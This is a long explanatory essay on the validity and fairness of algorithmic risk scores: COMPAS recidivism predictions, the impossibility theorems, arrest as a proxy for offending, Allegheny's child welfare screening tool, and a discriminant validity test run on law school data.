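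One of ProPublica's replies was wrong. It calculated likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest, and got 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. From this it inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But that likelihood also depends on the odds before the flag, which were 0.65 to 1 for white defendants and 1.06 to 1 for Black defendants. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratios gives a PPV of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants, so ProPublica's own table contradicts its inference.

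COMPAS also falls short of the company's standard when women are compared with men, though this got far less attention. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same label overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why the two measures conflict

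Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right, and a short derivation explains how that is possible. Take a group of *N* defendants, of whom a share *p* have a new arrest. The score catches all of these except the false negatives, so there are *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, on average. Dividing the mistaken flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the dispute:

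FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The base rate in the Broward data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants.

If a redesigned score gave both groups a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35%, the false positive rate would still be 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants, purely because the base rates differ. A developer could make the false positive rates equal while keeping the PPVs equal only by letting the false negative rates differ. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest, up from 28%.

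Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities and not just flags. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

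They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Within a group, let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Rearranging gives *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, then *p* must be the same too. The only exception is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the fraction on the left is undefined, and a calibrated score with those averages makes no mistakes.

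Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can almost meet the three conditions only if base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect. The results hold however the score is produced, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict. A yes-or-no flag can also avoid the conflict if it is never wrong about the people it flags, though no recidivism tool comes close to that. The PPV would then be 100% and the false positive rate zero in both groups, and the false negative rates could be equal whatever the base rates.

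A court cannot satisfy every fairness criterion at once, and which one it chooses depends on what a flag leads to. Suppose that a flag means twelve months in jail and no flag means none. Among people who would have had no new arrest, Black defendants would then serve 5.4 months on average and white defendants 2.8. Here Chouldechova leans towards letting the positive predictive values differ, for instance by using different cutoffs for the two groups, although two people with the same score may then be treated differently because of their race. Federal probation officers use another tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to direct help to people at high risk, and a false positive does much less harm in that setting.

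Defendants' records do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

### Arrest as a proxy for offending

All of these figures come from arrest records. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted new arrests as recidivism, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that risk tools predict "future arrest". Chouldechova raised the problem of label bias, noting that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest FBI statistics.

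Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by counting only arrests for violence. Police have less discretion over violent crime than over drug and traffic offences, for which ample evidence shows that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence also roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested whether arrests for violence are a reliable measure of violent offending. They used reports that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, and kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The reports show whether an arrest followed each of the roughly 3.5 million remaining incidents.

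| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested for every offence. Geography accounts for much of the gap. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police in each city arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but half of the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender happened in Memphis, where arrests were less common. Averaged across the states, the gap for simple assault shrank from 13 percentage points to 6, and the gap for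 rape and murder was 2 points.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. In a regression on the circumstances of each incident, the effect of race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, with the victim's race and the mix of offenders in the district.

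The study has serious limits. It includes only crimes that the police knew about, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Some agencies may not file incidents that end without an arrest, some arrests are of innocent people, and the records mostly class Hispanic people as white. The data also lack identifiers for offenders, so they cannot show how many repeat offenders escape arrest. The data are good evidence that arrest is an uneven measure of violent crime, but they do not give a correction factor for COMPAS, whose general score covers any misdemeanour or felony.

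Uneven arrest rates affect individual scores as well as comparisons between groups. Suppose a man in Memphis and a man in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing one simple assault that the police hear about. At the arrest rates above, the Memphis man has about a 10% chance of a new arrest and the Nashville man about 22%. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the Nashville man about twice as dangerous. Fogliato and colleagues point out that such a score would also understate the risk from people likely to commit rape, since few rapes lead to an arrest.

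### What unrecorded offences would do to the verdict

Reworking the Broward counts can show how much might depend on offences that led to no arrest. Suppose that 300 of the white defendants with no new arrest did reoffend, and that COMPAS had flagged them at the same rate as the rest of that group. Alternatively, suppose the same of 300 Black defendants with no new arrest.

| | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
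|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, by arrest | 51% | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, by arrest | 39% | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White defendants, with 300 unrecorded reoffenders | 52% | 23% | 55% | 67% |
| Black defendants, with 300 unrecorded reoffenders | 60% | 45% | 32% | 69% |

If the unrecorded reoffenders are white, the base rates are practically equal, and the company can no longer defend the unequal error rates by pointing to the conflict between the metrics. A flag is also wrong more often for Black defendants than for white ones. If the unrecorded reoffenders are Black, the base rates are further apart than the records suggest. A flagged Black defendant is then ten percentage points more likely to reoffend than a flagged white one, so by the company's standard the tool is too lenient towards Black defendants.

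The assumption about which missing defendants were flagged also matters. If we know only that 300 white defendants are missing, the true false positive rate for white defendants could be anywhere from 4% to 29%.

Both scenarios are hypothetical. The evidence on drug offences points towards the first and the evidence on robbery and assault towards the second, but the general recidivism score combines all these offences. The incompatibility theorems remain true, but whether and how strongly they apply to COMPAS depends on base rates of offending that nobody has measured.

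### How well COMPAS predicts arrest

Even as a forecast of arrest, COMPAS is not very accurate. ProPublica reported that it "correctly predicted" recidivism 61% of the time, but that figure is the PPV. COMPAS classified 65% of all defendants correctly, and predicting no new arrests at all would have been right 55% of the time. Only 20% of the people it flagged for violent recidivism were later arrested for violence. ProPublica put the concordance, a measure similar to the AUC that accounts for time, at 0.66 for the ten-point score. Northpointe found 0.68 in its own study and described values between 0.60 and 0.70 as low to moderate.

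Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked people recruited online to predict recidivism from short descriptions of Broward defendants. Individuals did slightly worse than COMPAS, and groups did slightly better. A simple model using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the study had no independent validation sample and had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of the questions concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. The second objection is fair, and it makes the result less surprising, but it does not refute it.

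A better objection is that the result depends on the conditions of the experiment. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and found that algorithms did better than people in more realistic settings, for example when new arrests were less common. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that judges could match an algorithm, though it is still good evidence that a secret formula adds little to what a person's age and record already predict.

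The Broward data also have defects. They lack outcomes for the time defendants spent in jail. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had required two years of follow-up for non-recidivists but not for recidivists. This kept too many recidivists in the data, which inflated the base rates and PPVs but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula from public data. Its results contradict some of ProPublica's claims about the formula's contents, and suggest that clerical and other errors may often produce wrong scores, which defendants can hardly detect while the formula is secret.

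The COMPAS dataset still became a standard test for new fairness methods. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) objected in *It's COMPASlicated* that such data contain measurement biases and errors that technical papers tend to ignore, and that improving a fairness metric on them does not necessarily make any court fairer.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Reliability is also a problem, because equally good models can disagree about the same person. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured this disagreement for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Its label is stricter than arrest, since a person counts as a recidivist only if they return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. This excludes arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but it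 still misses people who reoffend and are never caught.

Singh and Castillo labelled about 17,500 releases and built 78 simple scoring models with nearly the same accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. They compared the models' predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, but for about 30% of people, roughly 560, the classification depended on which of the 78 models was used. Most of them had scores close to the threshold.

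Singh and Castillo regard this disagreement as limited. It is far below the theoretical worst case, and earlier studies found substantial disagreement on the COMPAS data. They propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with their ordinary models, this reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28% and raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. The average of the accuracy for recidivists and the accuracy for non-recidivists stayed at about 70%, so the rule mainly replaces errors that harm prisoners with errors that harm the public. Adopting it may well be right, but that depends on how one values the two kinds of harm.

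The same test shows that overall accuracy can be misleading. The version of RisCanvi now in use classified 71.5% of these people correctly, but it missed 84% of those who reoffended. Because 71% did not reoffend, predicting that no one would reoffend would have been almost as accurate.

### Detention for predicted acts

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Holding people before trial because of their risk means locking them up for something they have not done. Critics argue that this fails to respect them as responsible agents, who might still choose not to offend, and that it changes the purpose of justice from rehabilitation to keeping people off the streets. Narayanan maintains that the question is separate from any comparison between groups, but does not take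 a side.

Better data would not answer this objection, which applies equally to a score that validly predicts offending and treats every group alike. The usual defence is that judges already detain people on their own predictions, and Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. If courts are going to detain people anyway, better predictions should mean fewer people detained needlessly. This is a reason to prefer a good score to a judge's hunch, but it assumes that courts are entitled to detain people on a prediction at all.

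Someone who accepts preventive detention still has to decide how much risk justifies it. If releasing a person who reoffends is *r* times as bad as detaining one who would not have, detention is worthwhile above a risk of 1/(1 + *r*). Chouldechova cites estimates of *r* from 2.6 to more than 15, which correspond to thresholds from 28% down to about 6%. In the Broward data, 45% of all defendants had a new arrest within two years, so a court using any of these thresholds would detain the average defendant. Most people would therefore doubt the ratios, but a validation study cannot produce better ones, because the right ratio depends on how much a society values liberty against safety.

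### Use in 2026

American courts still use COMPAS. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, 2024) found that its use in Broward County had reduced confinement for all groups but widened the differences between racial groups. County officials could draw opposite conclusions from that result, depending on whether their priority is jailing fewer people or treating groups equally.

The European Union's AI Act classes recidivism prediction as high-risk, which will require such systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and consistent. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the dates for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prison staff in Catalonia lowered a prisoner's RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors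 quoted the original score when opposing parole.

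## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a risk score that the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports about families to investigate. Two problems affect the tool. First, when nobody investigates a report, nobody finds out what was happening at home, just as a court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have reoffended. Second, child welfare offices' decisions change what happens next, since an investigation may bring the family help or lead a judge to remove a child.

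### The hotline decision

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse. Separate rules let hotline staff dismiss reports of a more general risk of harm, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The tool's score influences only decisions about these discretionary reports. They made up about 82% of all reports after the tool's introduction, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

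When a report arrives, a call screener checks the names against the county's data warehouse, and the software gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the cases in the developers' data, so a 20 means the top 5% for predicted risk. The family gets the highest score among its children.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes how the score affects screening. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the default is dismissal. Supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. Investigators never see the score.

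### From repeat reports to removals

The county wants to know which children will suffer serious abuse or neglect, but no record captures all of it, so the first version of the tool used two other labels instead. One model predicted whether a judge would order the child's removal from home within two years. Another predicted whether a family would be reported again in that time after the county dismissed a report about them. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores.

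The second version of the tool, which replaced the first in late 2018, predicts only removal. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* why it no longer predicts repeat reports. Predicting them raised a validity problem, because custody disputes can produce frequent calls about the same issue, so a high score need not indicate serious abuse. It also raised a fairness problem, because Black children are most over-represented at the reporting stage, and a model that predicts further reports carries this over into its scores.

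The second version uses 126 of 451 candidate variables. They include earlier reports, time in the county jail, juvenile probation, use of behavioural health services, a poverty rate, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. The developers also added the type of allegation, which the first version did not use.

On data held back from training, the AUC was 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children. About 55% of reports in which a child scored 20 led to a removal within two years. The developers had reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for the first version, but later found that this figure was inflated because they had split some siblings between the training and test data, which is a failure of internal validity.

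A similar model in California predicted foster care placement better than the manual checklist already in use there. Of the 7% of children whom the model rated riskiest, 75% went into foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group chosen using the checklist. This comparison, too, measures how well a tool predicts the child welfare system's own decisions.

### Removals among investigated families

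Let *X* stand for what the county's records show about a family, *D* for the screening decision (1 for an investigation, 0 for a dismissal) and *R* for a removal within two years. The developers had 82,211 records, each of one child in one report, but trained the second version only on the 45,801 that the county had investigated. For the others, a removal could appear in the records only if a later report led to an investigation. The model therefore estimates

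P(*R*=1 | *X*, *D*=1),

while screeners use it for every discretionary report. This is the problem of selective labels. The estimate would suit all reported families only if investigated and dismissed families with the same records had the same chance of a removal after an investigation. That is unlikely, because the screener also hears what the caller has to say.

Suppose 1,000 families have identical records. For 500 of them the caller describes something alarming, and for the other 500 something minor. The county investigates 400 of the alarming reports and 100 of the minor ones. If an investigation leads to removal in 30% of alarming cases and 5% of minor ones, there will be 125 removals in 500 investigations, or 25%. If the county had investigated all 1,000 families, there would have been 175 removals, or 17.5%. A model trained on the investigated cases without information about the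 call therefore overstates the risk for the whole group. Adding the type of allegation helps, but a category such as "neglect" leaves out much of what a screener hears.

### How help makes a family look safe

Now let *Y* record serious harm to a child within two years, and suppose that the county learns of every case, so that selective labels are no longer a problem. Write *Y*(1) for what happens if the county investigates and *Y*(0) for what happens if it does not. Only one of them ever occurs:

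*Y* = *D* × *Y*(1) + (1 − *D*) × *Y*(0).

A screener deciding whether to dismiss a report needs to know the risk if the county takes no action, P(*Y*(0)=1 | *X*). A model trained on recorded outcomes instead estimates P(*Y*=1 | *X*), and some of those outcomes come from families whom an investigation has already helped.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 families have a parent with severe depression, for which the county offers good treatment, and another 1,000 families have no stable home, and the county has nothing to offer them.

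| | Parent with depression | No stable home |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without an investigation | 40% | 20% |
| Harm after an investigation | 10% | 20% |
| Share investigated in the past | 90% | 50% |
| Harm in the records | 13% | 20% |

The 13% comes from 90 harmed children in the 900 families the county investigated and 40 in the 100 it dismissed. A score trained on these records would rate the families with depression as safer, although their children are twice as likely to be harmed if the county doesn't investigate. If the county could investigate only 1,000 families and followed the score, it would choose those without a stable home, and 600 children would be harmed. Investigating the families with depression instead would reduce the number to 300. Training only on investigated families would make the error worse, because the harm rate in the data would be 10% for families with depression,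 rather than 13%, against 20% for those without a stable home.

When the label is removal from the home, an investigation can distort it in either direction. The investigation may prevent a removal by bringing help, or lead to one by bringing officials into the home, and the records are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

### Estimating the risk of doing nothing

In 2020, Coston and other researchers proposed a remedy called counterfactual risk assessment, which Coston and colleagues summarise in their paper on validity. The model learns from what happened to families that the county dismissed, then estimates the risk every family would face without an investigation. In the example, a child was harmed in 40 of the 100 dismissed families with depression, which gives the correct risk of 40%. To test a model on the whole population, an analyst would count each of those 100 families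 ten times, because they represent 1,000 families, and would count each of the 500 dismissed families without a stable home twice.

This works only if *X* contains everything that affected both the screener's decision and the outcome. In symbols, P(*Y*(0)=1 | *X*) must equal P(*Y*=1 | *X*, *D*=0). The county must also have dismissed some families of every kind, or the model would have no outcomes to learn from for the kinds it never dismissed. Suppose screeners had dismissed those 100 families because a grandmother was looking after the children. The other 900 would then have a risk above 40%, and the model would underestimate the danger to them.

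Coston and colleagues describe what developers can still do when *X* is incomplete:

- If the missing facts are in the training data but unavailable when the call comes in, the model can still correct for them. Notes that staff type up afterwards might serve.
- If nobody recorded the facts at all, developers can calculate a range. Suppose the risk to the 900 investigated families, had the county dismissed them, was somewhere between 30% and 60%. The risk for all 1,000 would then be between 31% and 58%, still higher than for families without a stable home. With no assumption about the 900, the range would be 4% to 94%.
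- If something unrelated to the family affects the decision, developers can use it to compare a model with current practice. An example would be chance differences in whether a strict or a lenient screener answers the phone.

In Allegheny, neither repeat reports nor removals from the home work well as a label for such a model. The county records repeat reports for both dismissed and investigated families, but the developers dropped that label because it is a poor measure of serious harm. Removal is a closer measure, but it is mostly missing for dismissed families, so a model of removals cannot simply learn from those families what happens when the county does nothing.

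### Fairness gaps outside the recorded cases

Missing outcomes also distort comparisons between groups. In the analysis of New York police stops mentioned earlier, Kallus and Zhou found that equal error rates among the people stopped concealed disparities among all residents. A child welfare score could have the same problem. Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 200 children in serious danger, but the county investigates more readily in East.

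| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| In danger, family investigated | 160 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged by the score | 128 | 80 |
| In danger, report dismissed | 40 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged by the score | 12 | 30 |
| False negative rate, investigated families | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate, all reported families | 30% | 45% |

An audit of only the investigated families would find no gap, because the score does worst on children whose families the county dismissed, and more of those children live in West. Lenders could make the same mistake by checking only the loans they approved; the lending study found larger disparities among all applicants than among approved ones. Lenders have application forms from the people they turned down, and Allegheny has records on the families it dismissed. An analyst can use these to estimate error rates for everyone, but again only by assuming that no unrecorded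 fact affected both the decision and the outcome.

### The check against hospital injuries

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) includes the question "Doesn't the AFST just predict child welfare system decision-making?" The developers accept the concern as valid. To test it, they linked the county's reports to records from the children's hospital that most local families use. They did not use injuries to train the score, so this is a test of predictive validity.

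The results support the tool. Children with high scores were nine times as likely as those with low scores to have a hospital encounter for an abusive injury, and ten times as likely to have one for suicide or self-harm, according to *Study in JAMA Pediatrics confirms the value of predictive risk modelling* (2020), from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the developers' own research group. Scores had no association with cancer, which the researchers included as a placebo because abuse does not cause it. Vaithianathan described the study as "settling a longstanding debate" about removal as a proxy for harm.

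The large ratios compare the top 5% of scores with the bottom half, and even in the top group only about 2 children in 100 had an encounter for an abusive injury. The difference is much smaller at the threshold the county acts on. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the odds of a later encounter for an abusive injury were only 1.46 times as high for children who met the second version's high-risk rule as for other children. Injuries are also a poor measure of neglect, truancy or drug use, which are the usual subjects of the reports that screeners may dismiss.

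The same comparison by race raises further doubts. The table gives the odds of each kind of encounter for high-risk children relative to other children of the same race.

| Hospital encounter after the report | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Among children who were not Black, a high score was associated with cancer about as strongly as with abusive injury, and the cancer result was statistically significant. The association with cancer could be due to chance, since this was one of several tests. It could also mean that the score partly reflects how often a family uses the hospital, which would be a failure of discriminant validity.

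The score also tracked injuries less closely for Black children. Vaithianathan interprets this as a sign that the county may be under-protecting white children. Another possibility is that Black families get high scores at lower levels of danger. The odds in the table can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because each compares children within one group. That would require comparing injury rates for Black and white children with the same score.

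Research elsewhere gives reason to doubt that removal from home is a good label for the danger a child faces. *Racial Disparities in Foster Care Placement*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, covers 217,704 investigations in Michigan. Of the children who would have faced further maltreatment at home, 12% of Black children and 6% of white children went into foster care. If Allegheny's courts behave similarly, a model that predicts removals perfectly will give a Black child a higher score than a white child in equal danger. This disparity does not establish which group the system treats wrongly. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, found that the national racial gap in placement was five times as large among children at risk of further maltreatment as among other children, and suggest that the gap may reflect too few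 removals of white children.

### Racial gaps after the tool arrived

The county commissioned Stanford researchers to compare decisions in 2015 and 2016 with those from October 2019 to March 2021. They found that the gap between Black and white children shrank by 32% for investigations and 92% for cases opened, and disappeared for removals. Only the change in cases opened was statistically significant. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan used another method on the county's data and found significant reductions of 46%, 91% and 73% in the same three gaps. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls this study independent, though two of the three researchers helped build the tool. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado found that it halved the gap in investigations.

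The trial is the most convincing of these results, because COVID-19 and other changes in Allegheny over the same years may have affected the others. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20% for discretionary reports, but it also fell by 18% for abuse reports, where the tool does not affect the decision.

Taken together, the studies suggest that such tools probably narrow racial gaps in who gets investigated. However, both Allegheny studies adjust for the risk score when comparing Black and white children. If the score overstates the danger to Black children, the county could treat children with the same score alike and still investigate too many Black families.

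### How call workers used the score

In an early study by Chouldechova and others, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations that the tool's highest scores would have triggered. During the first year, a fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites this as evidence that staff do not rely on the tool too much. The finding also suggests that staff draw on other information about risk. Some of that information never enters the county's database, and such unrecorded facts make a counterfactual model unreliable.

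Kawakami and colleagues interviewed screeners and found that they did not know which facts went into the score or how much each counted. Some reran the software with slightly different data to find out, and some felt pressure to agree with the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, drew on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored scores in the middle of the range and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they explained that the algorithm relied on past records and lacked context. If staff elsewhere behave the same way, even a very accurate score may have little effect on most cases.

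### Objections on grounds of race, poverty and disability

Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of non-profit agencies, and most of the participants' comments on predictive tools were negative. The county published rebuttals to the writer Virginia Eubanks in 2018 and to the Associated Press in 2022. The main criticisms concern different questions, and in some of its replies the county answered a question the critics hadn't asked.

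| Criticism | Question | County's response |
|---|---|---|
| Removals reflect officials' decisions as well as harm | Validity | The developers checked scores against hospital injuries. |
| County databases hold more about families who depend on public services | Validity and fairness | The second version dropped welfare benefit records, but because the data had changed, and it added birth records that show whether Medicaid paid for the birth. |
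| Use of mental health services can affect a parent's score | Values, and validity if using services does not signal danger | The second version dropped most of these variables, again because the data had changed, and the developers planned to restore some. |
| The tool perpetuates racism | Fairness, and validity if the label is biased | Evaluations found smaller racial gaps. |
| The tool extends surveillance, and families need the money more | Values | The department considers that the concerns in the discussion groups "did not appear justified". |
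| Screeners cannot tell how the score works | Transparency | The department planned new training and feedback. |

The objection about mental health shows why the sorting matters. Suppose parents who use mental health services really are more likely to lose their children. Including the variable would then make the forecast more accurate, but it could still penalise disabled parents for getting treatment and discourage others from seeking it, so testing accuracy can't answer the objection. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a website that collects coverage of the department, lists an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department had begun scrutinising the tool.

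The county's ethical defence of the tool depends on its validity. Two academics who reviewed the tool before its launch found it ethically appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. On an earlier version of its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that staff using the old system dismissed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If a risk model defined those categories, as the wording suggests, the figures show how often staff disagreed with the model, and those disagreements were staff errors only if the model was right.

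### The tool in 2026

The county's website still described the tool as in use in late October 2026, and places including Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties have adopted similar ones. The county has changed its description of the score, though. An earlier page said it predicts "future involvement in child welfare", while the current Allegheny County Department of Human Services page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The hospital study offers some support for the new wording when the harm is an injury. There is no comparable test for neglect, and in 2024 the department still said the model was trained to predict a removal ordered by a judge.

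## A test for predicting the wrong thing, tried on law school admissions

The hospital study of Allegheny's scores used cancer as a placebo outcome, one the scores should not predict. A similar check might have caught the problem with an admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School in the United Kingdom. Its developers had trained it on past admissions decisions, and it learned to screen out women and applicants from racial minorities.

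Coston (2026) develops the idea into a statistical test of discriminant validity in *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms*, also titled *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The test compares how well a model predicts an outcome it is meant to predict with how well it predicts one it must not predict.

### How the test works

Suppose a law school wants to admit applicants who will do well. First-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam (the licensing exam for lawyers) each capture part of an applicant's success, but no record captures all of it. Coston calls these outcomes permissible proxies. Race and gender are impermissible proxies, and the score should track them less closely than it tracks success.

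An impermissible proxy can be something other than a protected characteristic, such as anxiety or chronic pain for a depression tool. It can also be a permitted input. Coston accepts that a recidivism score may use age, but asks whether the score adds anything beyond age.

If grades differ between groups, any model of grades will be somewhat associated with group membership. There is no agreed limit on this association, so Coston uses the permissible proxies as the benchmark.

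A model produces one number *s* for each applicant, and the first step is to turn that number into a separate probability for each outcome. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits the formula

P = 1/(1 + exp(*As* + *B*))

to data held back from training, with a different *A* and *B* for each outcome. A raw score of 0.6 might become a 60% chance of above-median first-year grades and a 97% chance of being white.

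The next step is to measure how wrong each probability was. Log loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so a confident mistake is very costly. Take a white student who passed the bar and got above-median grades throughout:

| Outcome | Calibrated probability | Log loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 97% | 0.03 | 1 |
| Passed the bar | 95% | 0.05 | 2 |
| Above-median cumulative grades | 62% | 0.48 | 3 |
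| Above-median first-year grades | 60% | 0.51 | 4 |

The test averages the impermissible proxy's rank over all students. If its losses were interchangeable with those of the other three outcomes, the expected average would be 2.5. The model passes if the average is significantly higher, meaning that it predicts race worse than it predicts success. To estimate how much the average could vary by chance, a computer repeatedly shuffles each student's four losses among the outcomes. When there is only one permissible proxy, the developer instead subtracts its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person, then uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences tend to be positive. This test uses the sign and relative size of each difference.

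A developer who runs enough tests will eventually get a pass by luck. Coston therefore recommends fixing the list and order of tests in advance. Each test uses the ordinary 5% threshold until the model fails to pass one, and any later test needs a correction. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

### Why a failure to pass is inconclusive

The test limits how often a bad model passes, but not how often a good model fails to pass. Imagine 200 models, 100 of them bad, meaning they predict race at least as well as they predict success. About 5 of the bad models will pass. If the samples are small, perhaps only 40 of the 100 good models will pass, so 60 of the 155 models that do not pass are good. Coston calls it an "inverse fallacy" to read the 5% error rate as the chance that a model which did not pass is good.

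But small samples don't plausibly explain every failure. With too little data, the p-value might be 0.2 or 0.5. A one-sided p-value close to 1 means that the losses differ clearly in the opposite direction, as they do in Coston's main failures.

### Three models of law school success

The data come from a study by the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reports that the study included about 23,000 of the roughly 40,000 students who started law school in autumn 1991, at 163 of the 172 accredited schools. According to *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015), nobody had done a comparable national study since.

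All of these people had already been admitted, so the data provide little evidence about the applicants an admissions office would reject. A student's grades may also depend on which school they attended. Both problems could make the LSAT and earlier grades look less useful than they would be for choosing among applicants.

Coston trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. Its only inputs were the LSAT score and undergraduate grades. Half the data went into training, a quarter into calibration and a quarter into the test.

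Coston trained two further models with LAFTR, a method meant to remove information about a chosen characteristic, which was race in one model and gender in the other. One network compresses the inputs into a new set of numbers, a second predicts grades from those numbers, and a third, the "adversary", predicts the characteristic from them. Training adjusts the first network to make the grade predictions more accurate and the adversary's predictions less accurate. The table gives the AUC of each model for each outcome, with race coded only as white or non-white.

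| Outcome | Plain model | Trained to hide race | Trained to hide gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cumulative grades | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Bar passage | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

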